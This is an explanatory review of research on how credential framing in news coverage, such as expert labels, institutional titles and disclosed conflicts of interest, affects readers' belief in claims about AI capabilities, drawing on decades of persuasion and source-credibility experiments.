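# How credential framing in news coverage shapes belief in AI capability claims

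## What is credential framing, and how could it change belief?

Credential framing is the way a news story describes a speaker's authority: a title, an institution, a prize, a field, or simply the label "expert". Almost all reporting on science and technology involves some of it, since reporters attribute claims to people and have to tell readers who those people are. Take one claim about artificial intelligence (AI) under three headlines:

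- AI will do most of an accountant's work by 2028, AI company chief says
- AI will do most of an accountant's work by 2028, university professor says
- AI will do most of an accountant's work by 2028, expert says

All three headlines make the same forecast and give no evidence for it, but a reader might still believe one more readily than another. A company chief probably knows what the company's engineers are building, but also has a product to sell. A professor seems more independent, although a reader can't tell from the headline whether the professor studies machine learning or an unrelated subject. A reader learns little more from the word "expert" than that someone at the newspaper thought the speaker worth quoting.

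Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. In the 1950s, persuasion researchers at Yale University divided it into two parts that are still used today. Expertise is the speaker's perceived ability to know the truth about the claim, and trustworthiness is their perceived willingness to say what they know. Because both are perceptions, a skilled engineer nobody has heard of has little source credibility, while a fraud can have a lot. Many readers would rate the company chief high on expertise but lower on trustworthiness, which is why the two parts need separate names.

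Some researchers divide trustworthiness further. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had 237 people read an invented blog post by an invented scientist and rate the scientist on pairs of opposite adjectives, such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The ratings fell into three clusters, which they labelled expertise, integrity and benevolence. Integrity and benevolence correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than either did with expertise (0.51 and 0.37, respectively), so the older division into two is still a fair simplification.

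### Claims and the evidence of their time

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do now, or will be able to do by some date. A claim is inflated if it overstates an AI ability or risk, given the evidence available at the time. It is dismissive if it denies or plays down an ability or risk more firmly than that evidence supported.

Both definitions judge a claim against the evidence available at the time. Suppose the company chief made the forecast about accountants after watching one demonstration on tidy, pre-sorted invoices, and software does do most of the work in 2028. The forecast came true, but it was still inflated because one demonstration couldn't support it. Now suppose a professor who had watched a free chatbot botch a single tax return replied that no AI would manage this by 2028, and the software never became reliable enough to do so. The professor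 was right, but the claim was still dismissive. Scoring claims only by how they turned out would reward luck. It would also ignore that people reading the news have to decide what to believe using the evidence available that day.

People can often disagree about what the evidence supported. Much of it comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a benchmark score is an inference about ability rather than a direct measurement of it. Even a modest claim can go beyond what the scores support. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined the top-ranked models on ten public leaderboards. More than half of the comparisons between them failed at least one condition that people usually take "state of the art" to imply, such as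 a lead of meaningful size or a lead across most of the tasks.

Claims that an AI system *cannot* do something are hard to prove with high confidence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because a model's performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and the wording of the request. The failed tax return is decent evidence that one chatbot, asked in one way, didn't do that return, but weak evidence that AI can't do tax returns.

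### Weighing the arguments or trusting the speaker

The elaboration likelihood model is the best-known explanation of why a description of the speaker might change what people believe. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it from the late 1970s to explain why attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, had no effect in others, and made it less persuasive in a few.

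In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe two routes by which a message can change an attitude. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the relevant arguments. On the central route, people examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they use a cue from the setting, such as the speaker's expertise, as a shortcut. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax plan. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and reworks last year's return under the new rules, while another favours the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

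How much people rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility depends on their motivation and ability to scrutinise the arguments. They rely on these cues more as either one drops, and less as they scrutinise the arguments more closely. Petty and Cacioppo note that even a highly motivated person may have to rely on the speaker if they lack the ability to judge the arguments. Under the model, attitudes that people reach by the central route should also last longer, resist counterarguments better and do more to guide behaviour.

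Petty and Cacioppo worked with topics such as compulsory exams for college students, so applying their model to AI news is an inference. It seems reasonable, mainly because laypeople rarely have the ability to check a scientific claim for themselves. Hendriks and colleagues describe how laypeople therefore ask whom to believe instead of what is true. Audiences use credentials, role labels and institutional affiliations to decide whom to believe, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026).

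Readers can't always check claims about AI for themselves, even though anyone can try a chatbot. Nobody can test a forecast for 2028, and the system in a news story may be unreleased or stronger than the free version. Specialists have trouble too. Companies tend to publish evaluations of what their models can do, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that they give limited detail on their methods and involve few outsiders. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university centre that helps to run the index, lists six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, as earning no points for basic information about the model, such as its size.

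According to *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, jurors rely on who the expert witness is when they can't follow the content, the testimony is heavy with jargon, they have no strong attitude on the issue, or they have no personal stake in it. Many AI stories meet the first two conditions. Personal stake varies more. An accountant reading about accountants has an obvious stake, which should supply motivation but doesn't improve the accountant's ability to judge a claim about machine learning.

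The condition about prior attitudes has the best evidence, and it limits how much influence to expect from a credential. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 54 data sets from studies that measured attitudes at least twice after a persuasive message. Low ability or motivation made the speaker's credibility more influential, but only among people who had no prior attitude on the topic and couldn't form one from the message. Among these people, the influence also faded quickly between the first and second measurements, which were about two weeks apart on average.

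Many people have firm views about AI in general, but a credential may still sway them on a specific claim they have no opinion about. Kumkale and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a lot about phones but has no opinion of a particular new brand. Similarly, most readers start with no opinion on whether a newly announced model can prepare a company's accounts. If these findings carry over, a credential should matter most for new, specific claims, and mostly for a short while. Repetition could make the effect last longer, since Petty and Cacioppo allow that attitudes from the peripheral route can become durable if people meet the cue often enough, and a few famous names do recur in AI coverage.

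*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022) distinguishes three effects a credential can have. People may use it as a shortcut and agree simply because an expert made the claim. They may think hard about the arguments but judge them more favorably, especially if the arguments are ambiguous. Or the speaker's identity may change how hard they think, as when someone takes a surprising position. A credential can therefore influence even people who read the whole article carefully.

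Psychologists disagree about whether there are two routes. Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar split between systematic thinking and rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea, shared by both theories, that the two ways of being persuaded differ in kind, and argue for a single process. The practical expectation about AI news is the same under either view, because a reader who can't assess the arguments has little to go on except the speaker. Using the speaker as a guide can be reasonable, since nobody has time to investigate every claim in the news and experts often do know better.

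### The path from paper to reader

Several people handle a claim before it reaches readers, and each can change the description of whoever made it. The claim itself can also change, as *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates with a made-up but typical case. Medical researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and by then outdated OpenAI model, without web search or other tools. Their abstract states that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "fail at clinical diagnosis". That weekend a headline reads "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Some of this broadening happens before any journalist is involved. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit of AI evaluations draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested.

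The credential accompanies the claim. It is most complete in the paper, which lists every author and where each works. If the claim starts with a product, the company's launch announcement takes the place of the paper, and the credential is the company's name.

Next, a university press officer writes the press release. The officer has an incentive to emphasize the university, so work by two doctoral students and their supervisor can become "a study from" a famous institution. Press officers can also overstate the finding, which is a separate problem from credential framing, though the two may occur together.

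The reporter has the most freedom. One person may be a professor, a prizewinner and a paid adviser to an AI start-up, and the reporter chooses which of these to print. Mentioning the prize makes the person seem more expert, and leaving out the start-up keeps them from seeming less trustworthy. The reporter may also bring in an outside commentator with new credentials, or omit the researchers' names. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) documents that science reporters name and quote authors from some ethnic groups much more often than authors from other groups who did comparable research.

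An editor, rather than the reporter, often writes the headline. It has room for only a word or two about the speaker, so a full description in the fourth paragraph shrinks to "expert", "scientists" or "MIT study".

Many people see only the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that about 75% of the forwarded links were shared by people who hadn't clicked on them. Those people would have missed a qualification in the article's fourth paragraph. Someone sharing a link can also describe the source differently in their post, changing "a researcher" to "a top scientist" for everyone who sees it.

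### How researchers study it

Researchers use content analysis to find out what the news contains. They draw a sample of stories, write rules for classifying them, such as whether a story names the speaker's employer, and have people or software apply the rules to each story. Usually two people classify some of the same stories independently to check that they agree. This method measures how often reporters write "expert", but not how readers interpret the word.

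Such studies often report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60% of one set of stories exaggerate and 20% of another, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25 and the odds ratio is 6, although exaggeration is only three times as common. Small yearly ratios can compound over time. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the odds of an abstract making a claim about AI as a category were multiplied by 1.23 with each later year of publication, which would take a share of 50% to about 55% in a year.

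Measuring how a credential affects belief requires a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a text that differ in one respect, such as the speaker's title, and compare what the groups believe afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce suggests that the title affected belief.

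It is hard to isolate the effect of a source's credibility, because a story in the *New York Times* also differs from the same story on a personal blog in familiarity and political colour. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, "24hr Nation". They told some of their roughly 2,500 American participants that it had won a prize for independent journalism, told others that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism, and told the rest nothing about prizes. The mock prize cut trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale. Participants then read opinion pieces from 24hr Nation. The outlet's reputation made some difference to how persuasive they found the pieces on gun control and tariffs, but no detectable difference for a less partisan piece on shortening working hours to save jobs. An experiment on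 credentials therefore has to measure both trust in the source and belief in what it publishes, since the first can change without the second.

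## Does an expert label make a claim more believable?

An early experiment on source credibility included a capability claim. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students an article on whether anyone could build a practicable atomic-powered submarine at the time, a few years before the US Navy launched its first. At the end of the same article, some students saw the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others saw the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

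### Oppenheimer and Pravda

The submarine was one of four topics. The others were whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955. Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of each article, with much the same facts but opposite conclusions. They credited each version to a source the students trusted in some booklets and to one they distrusted in others, so Oppenheimer was the named source for both submarine articles. Every student read about all four topics, with two trusted sources and two distrusted ones.

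The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after, and four weeks later. The opinion questions didn't mention the sources. A question such as "do you agree with Oppenheimer that...?" would partly measure how people feel about Oppenheimer.

The table shows the share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share who moved away from it. The four-week figures are the sum of the immediate change and the later change.

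| Topic | Trusted source | Straight after | Four weeks later | Distrusted source | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarine | Oppenheimer | 36% | 20% | *Pravda* | 0% | 14% |
| Steel shortage | Bulletin of a national planning board | 23% | 11% | Right-wing columnist | −4% | 12% |
| Antihistamines | Medical journal | 23% | 16% | Mass-market picture magazine | 13% | 20% |
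| Cinemas | *Fortune* | 13% | 3% | Film-gossip columnist | 17% | 10% |
| All four | | 23% | 12% | | 7% | 14% |

The submarine article produced the largest immediate gap, while the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* on the future of cinemas. Perhaps the students felt able to judge cinemas for themselves but knew nothing about naval reactors. Hovland and Weiss didn't test that explanation. The groups were also small. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and the 36% for Oppenheimer represents a net change of nine readers out of 25.

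Students learned about as much from a distrusted source as from a trusted one. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one. But the source's name did affect whether they accepted the conclusion.

The experiment had no group that read the articles without a source. It therefore can't separate how much Oppenheimer's name added from how much *Pravda*'s took away, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged. In news stories, the alternative to an expert label is usually a vaguer label or none, so later experiments that include an unlabelled version are a better guide to the label's effect.

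### The sleeper effect

Across the four topics, the trusted sources' lead of 16 percentage points had vanished after four weeks, because agreement with the trusted sources fell and agreement with the distrusted ones rose. Hovland and two other colleagues had already named such an increase over time the sleeper effect, after seeing a similar pattern among soldiers who watched an army film.

Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers learn an article's content equally well whoever wrote it, but resist accepting it from a source they distrust. As the weeks pass, readers recall the content without thinking of the source, even if they haven't forgotten the source altogether, so they no longer have a reason to resist. Still, many did forget. Among students who hadn't shared the distrusted source's view beforehand, 93% could name the source straight after reading and 55% could four weeks later.

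There is better evidence that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed than that agreement with distrusted sources rose. The significance test Hovland and Weiss reported compares the change for trusted sources with the change for distrusted ones, and the rise on its own was 7 points, or nine readings out of 122. The closing gap also fits the rapid fading that Kumkale and colleagues found when they pooled later studies.

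If the effect carries over to AI news, a reader who dismisses a forecast because of its source may remember the forecast a month later without recalling why they doubted it. Hovland and Weiss expected no such effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Some well-known figures in AI are probably linked to their positions this closely, but an unnamed "expert" is not.

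### When the credential outweighs the arguments

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the speaker's expertise and the quality of the arguments separately. They told 145 University of Missouri students that the university was considering policy changes, then played them a recording that argued for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate.

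Half the students were told that the recording was based on a report by a commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard strong arguments, such as data showing that the exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The rest heard weak ones, such as the story of the author's friend who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half also believed the changes would come in the next year, when they would have to take the exam themselves, and the rest that the changes would come in ten years.

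The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. When the exam was ten years away, agreement was about 0.7 higher when the source was the professor's commission than when it was the high-school class, but only about 0.3 higher with strong arguments than with weak ones. When the exam was a year away, the difference between the sources shrank to about 0.1, and the difference between strong and weak arguments grew to about 1.1.

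The credential looks less powerful when the results are compared with those of 18 students who heard no recording. Only the students who heard strong arguments about an exam in the next year were significantly more favourable than this group. When the exam was ten years away, students who heard the commission agreed more than those who heard the high-school class, but neither group differed reliably from students who had heard nothing. The gap between the expert and the non-expert therefore doesn't prove that the expert persuaded anyone, although Petty and colleagues could easily have missed a real shift with only 18 students in the comparison group.

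The students also rated how qualified the author was to speak on the topic, on a scale from 1 to 11. The commission averaged 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. The quality of the arguments made a bigger difference. Authors averaged 7.6 with strong arguments and 4.9 with weak ones, even though students were told to set aside their feelings about what the author had said. People infer expertise from the content as well as the title, so a fluent, well-argued article can make an obscure author seem like an expert.

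### How large is the effect?

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research*, pooled experiments on how a message's source affects persuasion. On average, differences between sources explained 9% of the variation in persuasion. Comparisons between an expert and a non-expert had the largest effect, at 16%. With two groups of equal size, that is a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations, larger than the commission's advantage even when the exam was ten years away.

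An expert label in an ordinary news story probably has a much smaller effect. The 9% is an average of only the studies that reported significant findings, which pushes it up. In an experiment with 50 people per group, for example, a difference has to explain about 4% of the variation to count as significant, so the average excludes any smaller effect from a study of that size. Many experiments also use extreme contrasts, such as a Princeton professor and a high-school class, while reporters usually choose between much closer labels, such as "professor", "researcher" and "expert".

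Researchers disagree less about the direction of the effect than about its size. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, but can be a liability under certain conditions. For example, Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that when people could infer their views from their own behaviour, the less credible source left them with a more positive attitude. One interpretation is that people who go along with a highly credible expert can attribute this to the expert's influence, whereas people who go along with a less credible speaker conclude that they must really agree.

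### Labels and judged credibility

Many newer experiments ask people to rate how credible or accurate a text is, and expert labels tend to raise these ratings. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) tested meaningless statements in 24 countries. People generally found them more credible when they were attributed to a scientist than to a spiritual guru.

Real posts and articles offer at least some evidence, but readers may not use it much. For *Revealing complexities when adult readers engage in the credibility evaluation* (2023), Kuutila, Kiili and colleagues collected 8,380 credibility ratings from 844 people, who each judged about ten short social media posts on health. The researchers varied the author's expertise, gender and ethnicity, whether the claim was accurate, and whether the post supported it with research, testimony, consensus or personal experience. Ratings depended most on whether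 the post matched what the reader already believed and whether the author was an expert, and relatively little on the quality of the evidence. This was true of both accurate and inaccurate posts, so an expert label could make a false claim seem more credible too.

A post that mentions its evidence in a few words gives readers little to assess, and many people find research evidence hard to grade. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study of 82 undergraduates who recognized that anecdotes were weak evidence but struggled to distinguish research that can show a cause from research that shows only a correlation. They also cite an experiment in which better evidence made laypeople's statements more credible but did not affect the credibility of experts' statements. If that pattern is general, an expert label may lead readers to stop checking the evidence for a claim.

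The effect is inconsistent even for credibility ratings. *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise affects message credibility in science communication*, a 2026 preprint, covers three experiments on science texts. In the first, 203 readers found a text more credible when they believed its author had high expertise, and the author's gender made no difference. A repeat of the test with 182 other readers showed no effect of expertise or gender. The third experiment, with 206 readers, separated academic from personal expertise, and only academic expertise raised the text's credibility.

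The failed replication is weak evidence against the effect. If the 182 readers were split evenly, about 90 saw each label. An experiment of that size would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about three times in four, but a difference of 0.2 only about one time in four. Mixed results would be expected if the effect is real but small.

AI news often quotes people from neighbouring subjects, so it is important to know whether an expert's field affects belief. Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, describes an experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris. He showed 1,054 American adults four claims, about immigration and crime, tax revenue, genetically modified food, and climate change. He attributed the claims to an expert in a particular field, to "a scientist", or to nobody in particular,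 depending on the group.

Naming any expert made the claims seem somewhat more accurate, mostly the ones on tax and climate. On climate, the label changed conservatives' ratings but not liberals'. The expert's field had no consistent effect, even though participants said they trusted some fields more than others. Conservatives trusted all the experts less than liberals did, but the gap was smaller for economists and agricultural scientists than for sociologists and environmental scientists. At least on climate, both specialists had some relevant knowledge, so the lack of a consistent effect of field doesn't show that readers would believe a geologist about taxes as readily as they would an economist.

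### When opinions don't follow the label

Expert labels look weaker in experiments that track people's own opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

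The message raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose about 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human policy expert label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label. Together, these estimates imply that the expert label added a little over one point compared with no label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

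Inattention doesn't explain the result, since about nine in ten people in the labelled groups believed what the researchers had told them about the author. The choice of topics doesn't explain it either. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which few people had firm views, and Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility matters most when people lack firm views.

The messages may partly explain this result. Gallegos and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements, so every reader saw expert endorsements whatever the label said. "Policy expert" is also a weak credential, with no name, university or prize. A famous scientist's name might well have more effect on a one-line forecast with no supporting evidence. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about three points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

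Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess gave an invented outlet, 24hr Nation, either a good or a bad reputation, which allows a direct comparison between trust and persuasion. The effect on trust had fallen by about half, but was still detectable, about six days after participants last read about the outlet's reputation. The effect on opinions was less consistent. On a five-point scale, an article in favour of tariffs moved opinion 0.38 points towards its position among people who had read that the outlet was reputable, and 0.18 points away from it among people who knew nothing about the outlet. The difference is not clearly a benefit of credibility, because the article also seemed to do better among people who had read that the outlet was disreputable than among those who knew nothing about it. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that both descriptions may have made the outlet more familiar.

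The outlet's reputation made no detectable difference on the topic of shorter working hours, although this was the least politicised topic and the elaboration likelihood model would predict the largest effect there. The article on that topic had no measurable effect at first, but there was a gain of 0.19 points in the next round of the survey, regardless of what participants had read about the outlet.

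Results like these have led some researchers to question the assumption that a credible source is persuasive. *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* (2025) notes that the polarisation of science and the erosion of expert authority complicate this assumption. Retiring the concept seems premature, since it still predicts a good deal about how people rate speakers and texts. The problem is treating those ratings as a measure of persuasion.

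### Rating the speaker, believing the claim and acting on it

Expert labels can affect whether people rate the speaker as credible, whether they believe the claim, and how they behave. People often cite a study of one of these outcomes as if it had also measured the others.

Labels most reliably change how people rate the speaker. They did so in the Missouri experiment, and descriptions of 24hr Nation had a clear effect on trust in the outlet that lasted for days. This is partly because someone who has just read that the author is a professor can use mostly that label to answer how qualified the author is.

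Expert labels often raise ratings of a text's credibility or accuracy, as in the studies by Kuutila and colleagues and Reyes Cordova, but they affect belief in the claim less, and the result depends on how researchers measure belief. A reader can call a post credible because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, without changing their own view. Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages didn't necessarily match how much the messages persuaded them. A poll that finds more trust in professors than in company chiefs therefore doesn't show which group would change more minds about AI.

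The design of an experiment can also make a label more noticeable than it would be in the news. In the study by Kuutila and colleagues, people rated about ten posts in a row from different kinds of author, which encourages them to compare authors. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, each person saw one message with one label or none, which is closer to reading a single article. This difference in design may explain some of the difference in results, although Yale students also saw a mixture of sources and did change their opinions.

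Evidence about behaviour is harder to interpret, because researchers often ask people what they intend to do, and many people who intend to get vaccinated or buy a product never do. *Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a review of 61 studies, found that a message's source influenced intentions more consistently than its framing, and that experts and family doctors were among the most effective sources. Ismagilova, Slade and Rana (2020) combined 20 papers on online reviews in *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* and found that a reviewer's expertise was associated with readers' intention to buy.

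*Science and knowledge translation strategies to the public during health emergencies* reviewed 48 randomised trials of public health messages, many of which used experts or other credible sources. Of the 40 trials with behavioural outcomes, 28 reported significant benefits, but the review counted intentions, such as planning to wear a mask, as behaviour. Only one of the 48 trials measured health outcomes, and it found no significant difference.

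## Do readers discount a speaker who stands to gain?

A speaker has a vested interest in a claim if they would gain money, professional advantage or reputation from people believing it. The company chief who made the forecast about accountants has one, because the forecast helps sell the company's software. The forecast is therefore weak evidence, though it may still be true, because the chief would probably say much the same whether or not the software was on course to do the work. If the chief instead announced that the software still made too many mistakes for accountants to rely on, that would be much stronger evidence, because few executives would say that about a product that worked.

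A reader should therefore ask how likely this speaker would be to make this claim if it were false. That depends on the claim as much as on the speaker. The chief's praise for the software is weak evidence, but an admission of its faults is strong evidence, even though a headline would give the same job title in both cases.

### Arguing against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, tested this reasoning by attributing statements about the courts to a habitual criminal in some versions and to a respected official in others. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for more lenient courts, but about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment to illustrate that people seem more trustworthy when they have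 nothing to gain.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978). Participants read about a small town whose main employer had to choose between an expensive change to its waste disposal and a gradual one that might ruin the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied his background (industry or environmental causes) and his audience (the company's workers, or a mixture of environmentalists and people with tourist businesses).

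A candidate's background and audience gave participants two different reasons for doubt. A candidate with a background in environmental causes might sincerely hold a one-sided view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. A candidate speaking to environmentalists might be telling them what they wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. Participants judged the first candidate sincere and the second insincere, but found both less persuasive than a candidate whose background or audience suggested the opposite position.

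Both biases could affect claims about AI. An engineer who has spent twenty years on neural networks may sincerely overrate them, while an executive addressing investors may not believe the pitch. Showing that a speaker is sincere rules out only the reporting bias.

Wood lists several other experiments in which taking an unexpected position helped speakers, but the effect didn't always appear. In Koeske and Crano (1968), speakers who took the expected position lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers about whom participants had no expectations. In at least one comparison, a reluctant witness was only about as persuasive as a neutral one. Wood also suspected that surprise would stop helping once a position was too extreme for the audience to accept, because people would then attribute the position to something other than the facts. That limit may apply to warnings that AI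 could wipe out humanity, which are among the most extreme claims in the news.

### Conflicts of interest and fraud

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how much support a claim loses when readers learn that the researcher had something to gain. They ran the experiment with 439 American students and repeated it with 199 adults from an online survey panel. Each person read twelve short scientific claims, each attributed to a named "Dr.", and six of the claims came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both.

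One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Versions of the extra sentence stated that the researcher had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, that the study had no control group, or that an ethics committee had caught him fabricating data. Milder versions criticised his university or his care as a researcher. The table gives the average fall in support on a six-point scale, relative to people who read only the claim.

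| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

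In both samples, a conflict of interest, a flawed study and either kind of fraud did about the same damage, with no reliable differences between them. The attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

The consultancy did as much harm as fabrication, which is strange because a paid consultant's study may still be sound, whereas invented data are no evidence at all. Students who saw one of the claims on its own gave it an average of 3.03, where 1 meant strong support and 6 strong opposition. If that claim was typical, the conflict of interest moved readers just past the middle of the scale, roughly where they might have been without hearing of the study, so they seem to have disregarded the consultant's finding altogether.

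The effect is probably smaller in ordinary news. Barnes and colleagues used invented or obscure claims so that nobody would have a firm opinion beforehand, and put the conflict of interest in its own sentence directly after the claim. The weak results for competence don't show that readers ignore expertise, because every researcher kept the title "Dr." and a rumour of sloppiness is a much milder charge than fraud.

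Readers who heavily discount speakers who stand to gain are easy to exploit. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Similar allegations could discredit an accurate claim about AI from anyone who has ever taken a company's money.

### An interest mentioned in passing

News stories usually mention a conflict of interest, if at all, in half a sentence about someone's other job, and rarely as an attack. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, tested a discreet disclosure on Dutch psychiatrists, 395 of whom completed the survey. Each read the abstract of an invented trial of an invented drug. Some versions listed the second author as a consultant to a drug company and ended with a note that the company had funded the trial.

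The psychiatrists rated the abstract's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosures and 4.76 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet they gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results. They didn't apply this general view to the abstract, perhaps because some of them never noticed the disclosures. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on confidence in the conclusions.

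*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises several other experiments in which disclosing industry funding did lower people's trust in the researchers or their opinion of the research. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* notes that disclosure may also raise readers' trust, presumably because a speaker who admits to an interest seems candid.

Prominence might explain some of this disagreement, but the experiments also differ in their participants and materials. The evidence on timing is cleaner. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read an invented news report about a waterworks that closed after fish died. One source blamed a company, and another later withdrew the accusation. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers, and participants learned which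 just before each statement or only after it. The sources' credibility affected later judgements only when participants learned about it beforehand.

Hey and colleagues varied credibility in general, not vested interest, but their explanation would cover both. On their account, people build up a picture of events as they read and don't revise it when they find out who was speaking. If so, readers who learn only in a story's last paragraph that its AI expert advises a start-up won't change their picture of events.

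Many news stories don't mention what a speaker stands to gain. *Reporting Science and Conflicts of Interest in the Lay Press* (Cook, Boyd and colleagues, 2007) examined 1,152 American news stories about science from 2004 and 2005. Only 11% reported the researchers' financial ties, and about 5% reported those of the people quoted. Some of the other researchers had no ties to report, so Cook and colleagues checked 73 of the journal articles behind stories that mentioned none. Twenty of these articles (27%) declared financial ties that the reporter could have mentioned. The sample is old and did not cover AI, but AI researchers often have ties to companies too.

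### Who should correct a claim?

People often keep relying on a claim after someone retracts it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, tested whether a retraction from the right source could weaken this effect. In their first experiment, 53 Australian students read a set of news reports, including one that blamed a mining company for polluting a river. In most of the reports, someone later denied the claim, and the researchers varied that person's expertise and trustworthiness separately. They then scored how much the students' answers still relied on the claim, from 0 to 10.

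Without a retraction, the average score was 5.3. When a trustworthy source made the retraction, the score fell to about 4.4, whether or not the source was an expert. When an untrustworthy source made it, the score was 5.0 for non-experts and 5.2 for experts, so the retraction had almost no effect. Guillory and Geraci (2013) had found the same pattern with a story about a politician and a bribe.

The result didn't hold up in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, with 68 students, where retractions failed regardless of the source. The score was 4.9 with no retraction, 5.2 after a trustworthy source's retraction and 5.9 after an untrustworthy one's. It was 3.1 when the report never included the claim. Ecker and Antonio suspect the students dismissed the retractions because they had been asked to rate the credibility of every message as they read. They also cite Walter and Tukachinsky's (2020)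 analysis of earlier research, in which the credibility of the person making the retraction had no significant effect. The evidence that trustworthiness matters more than expertise is therefore thin, though it fits the experiments on conflicts of interest.

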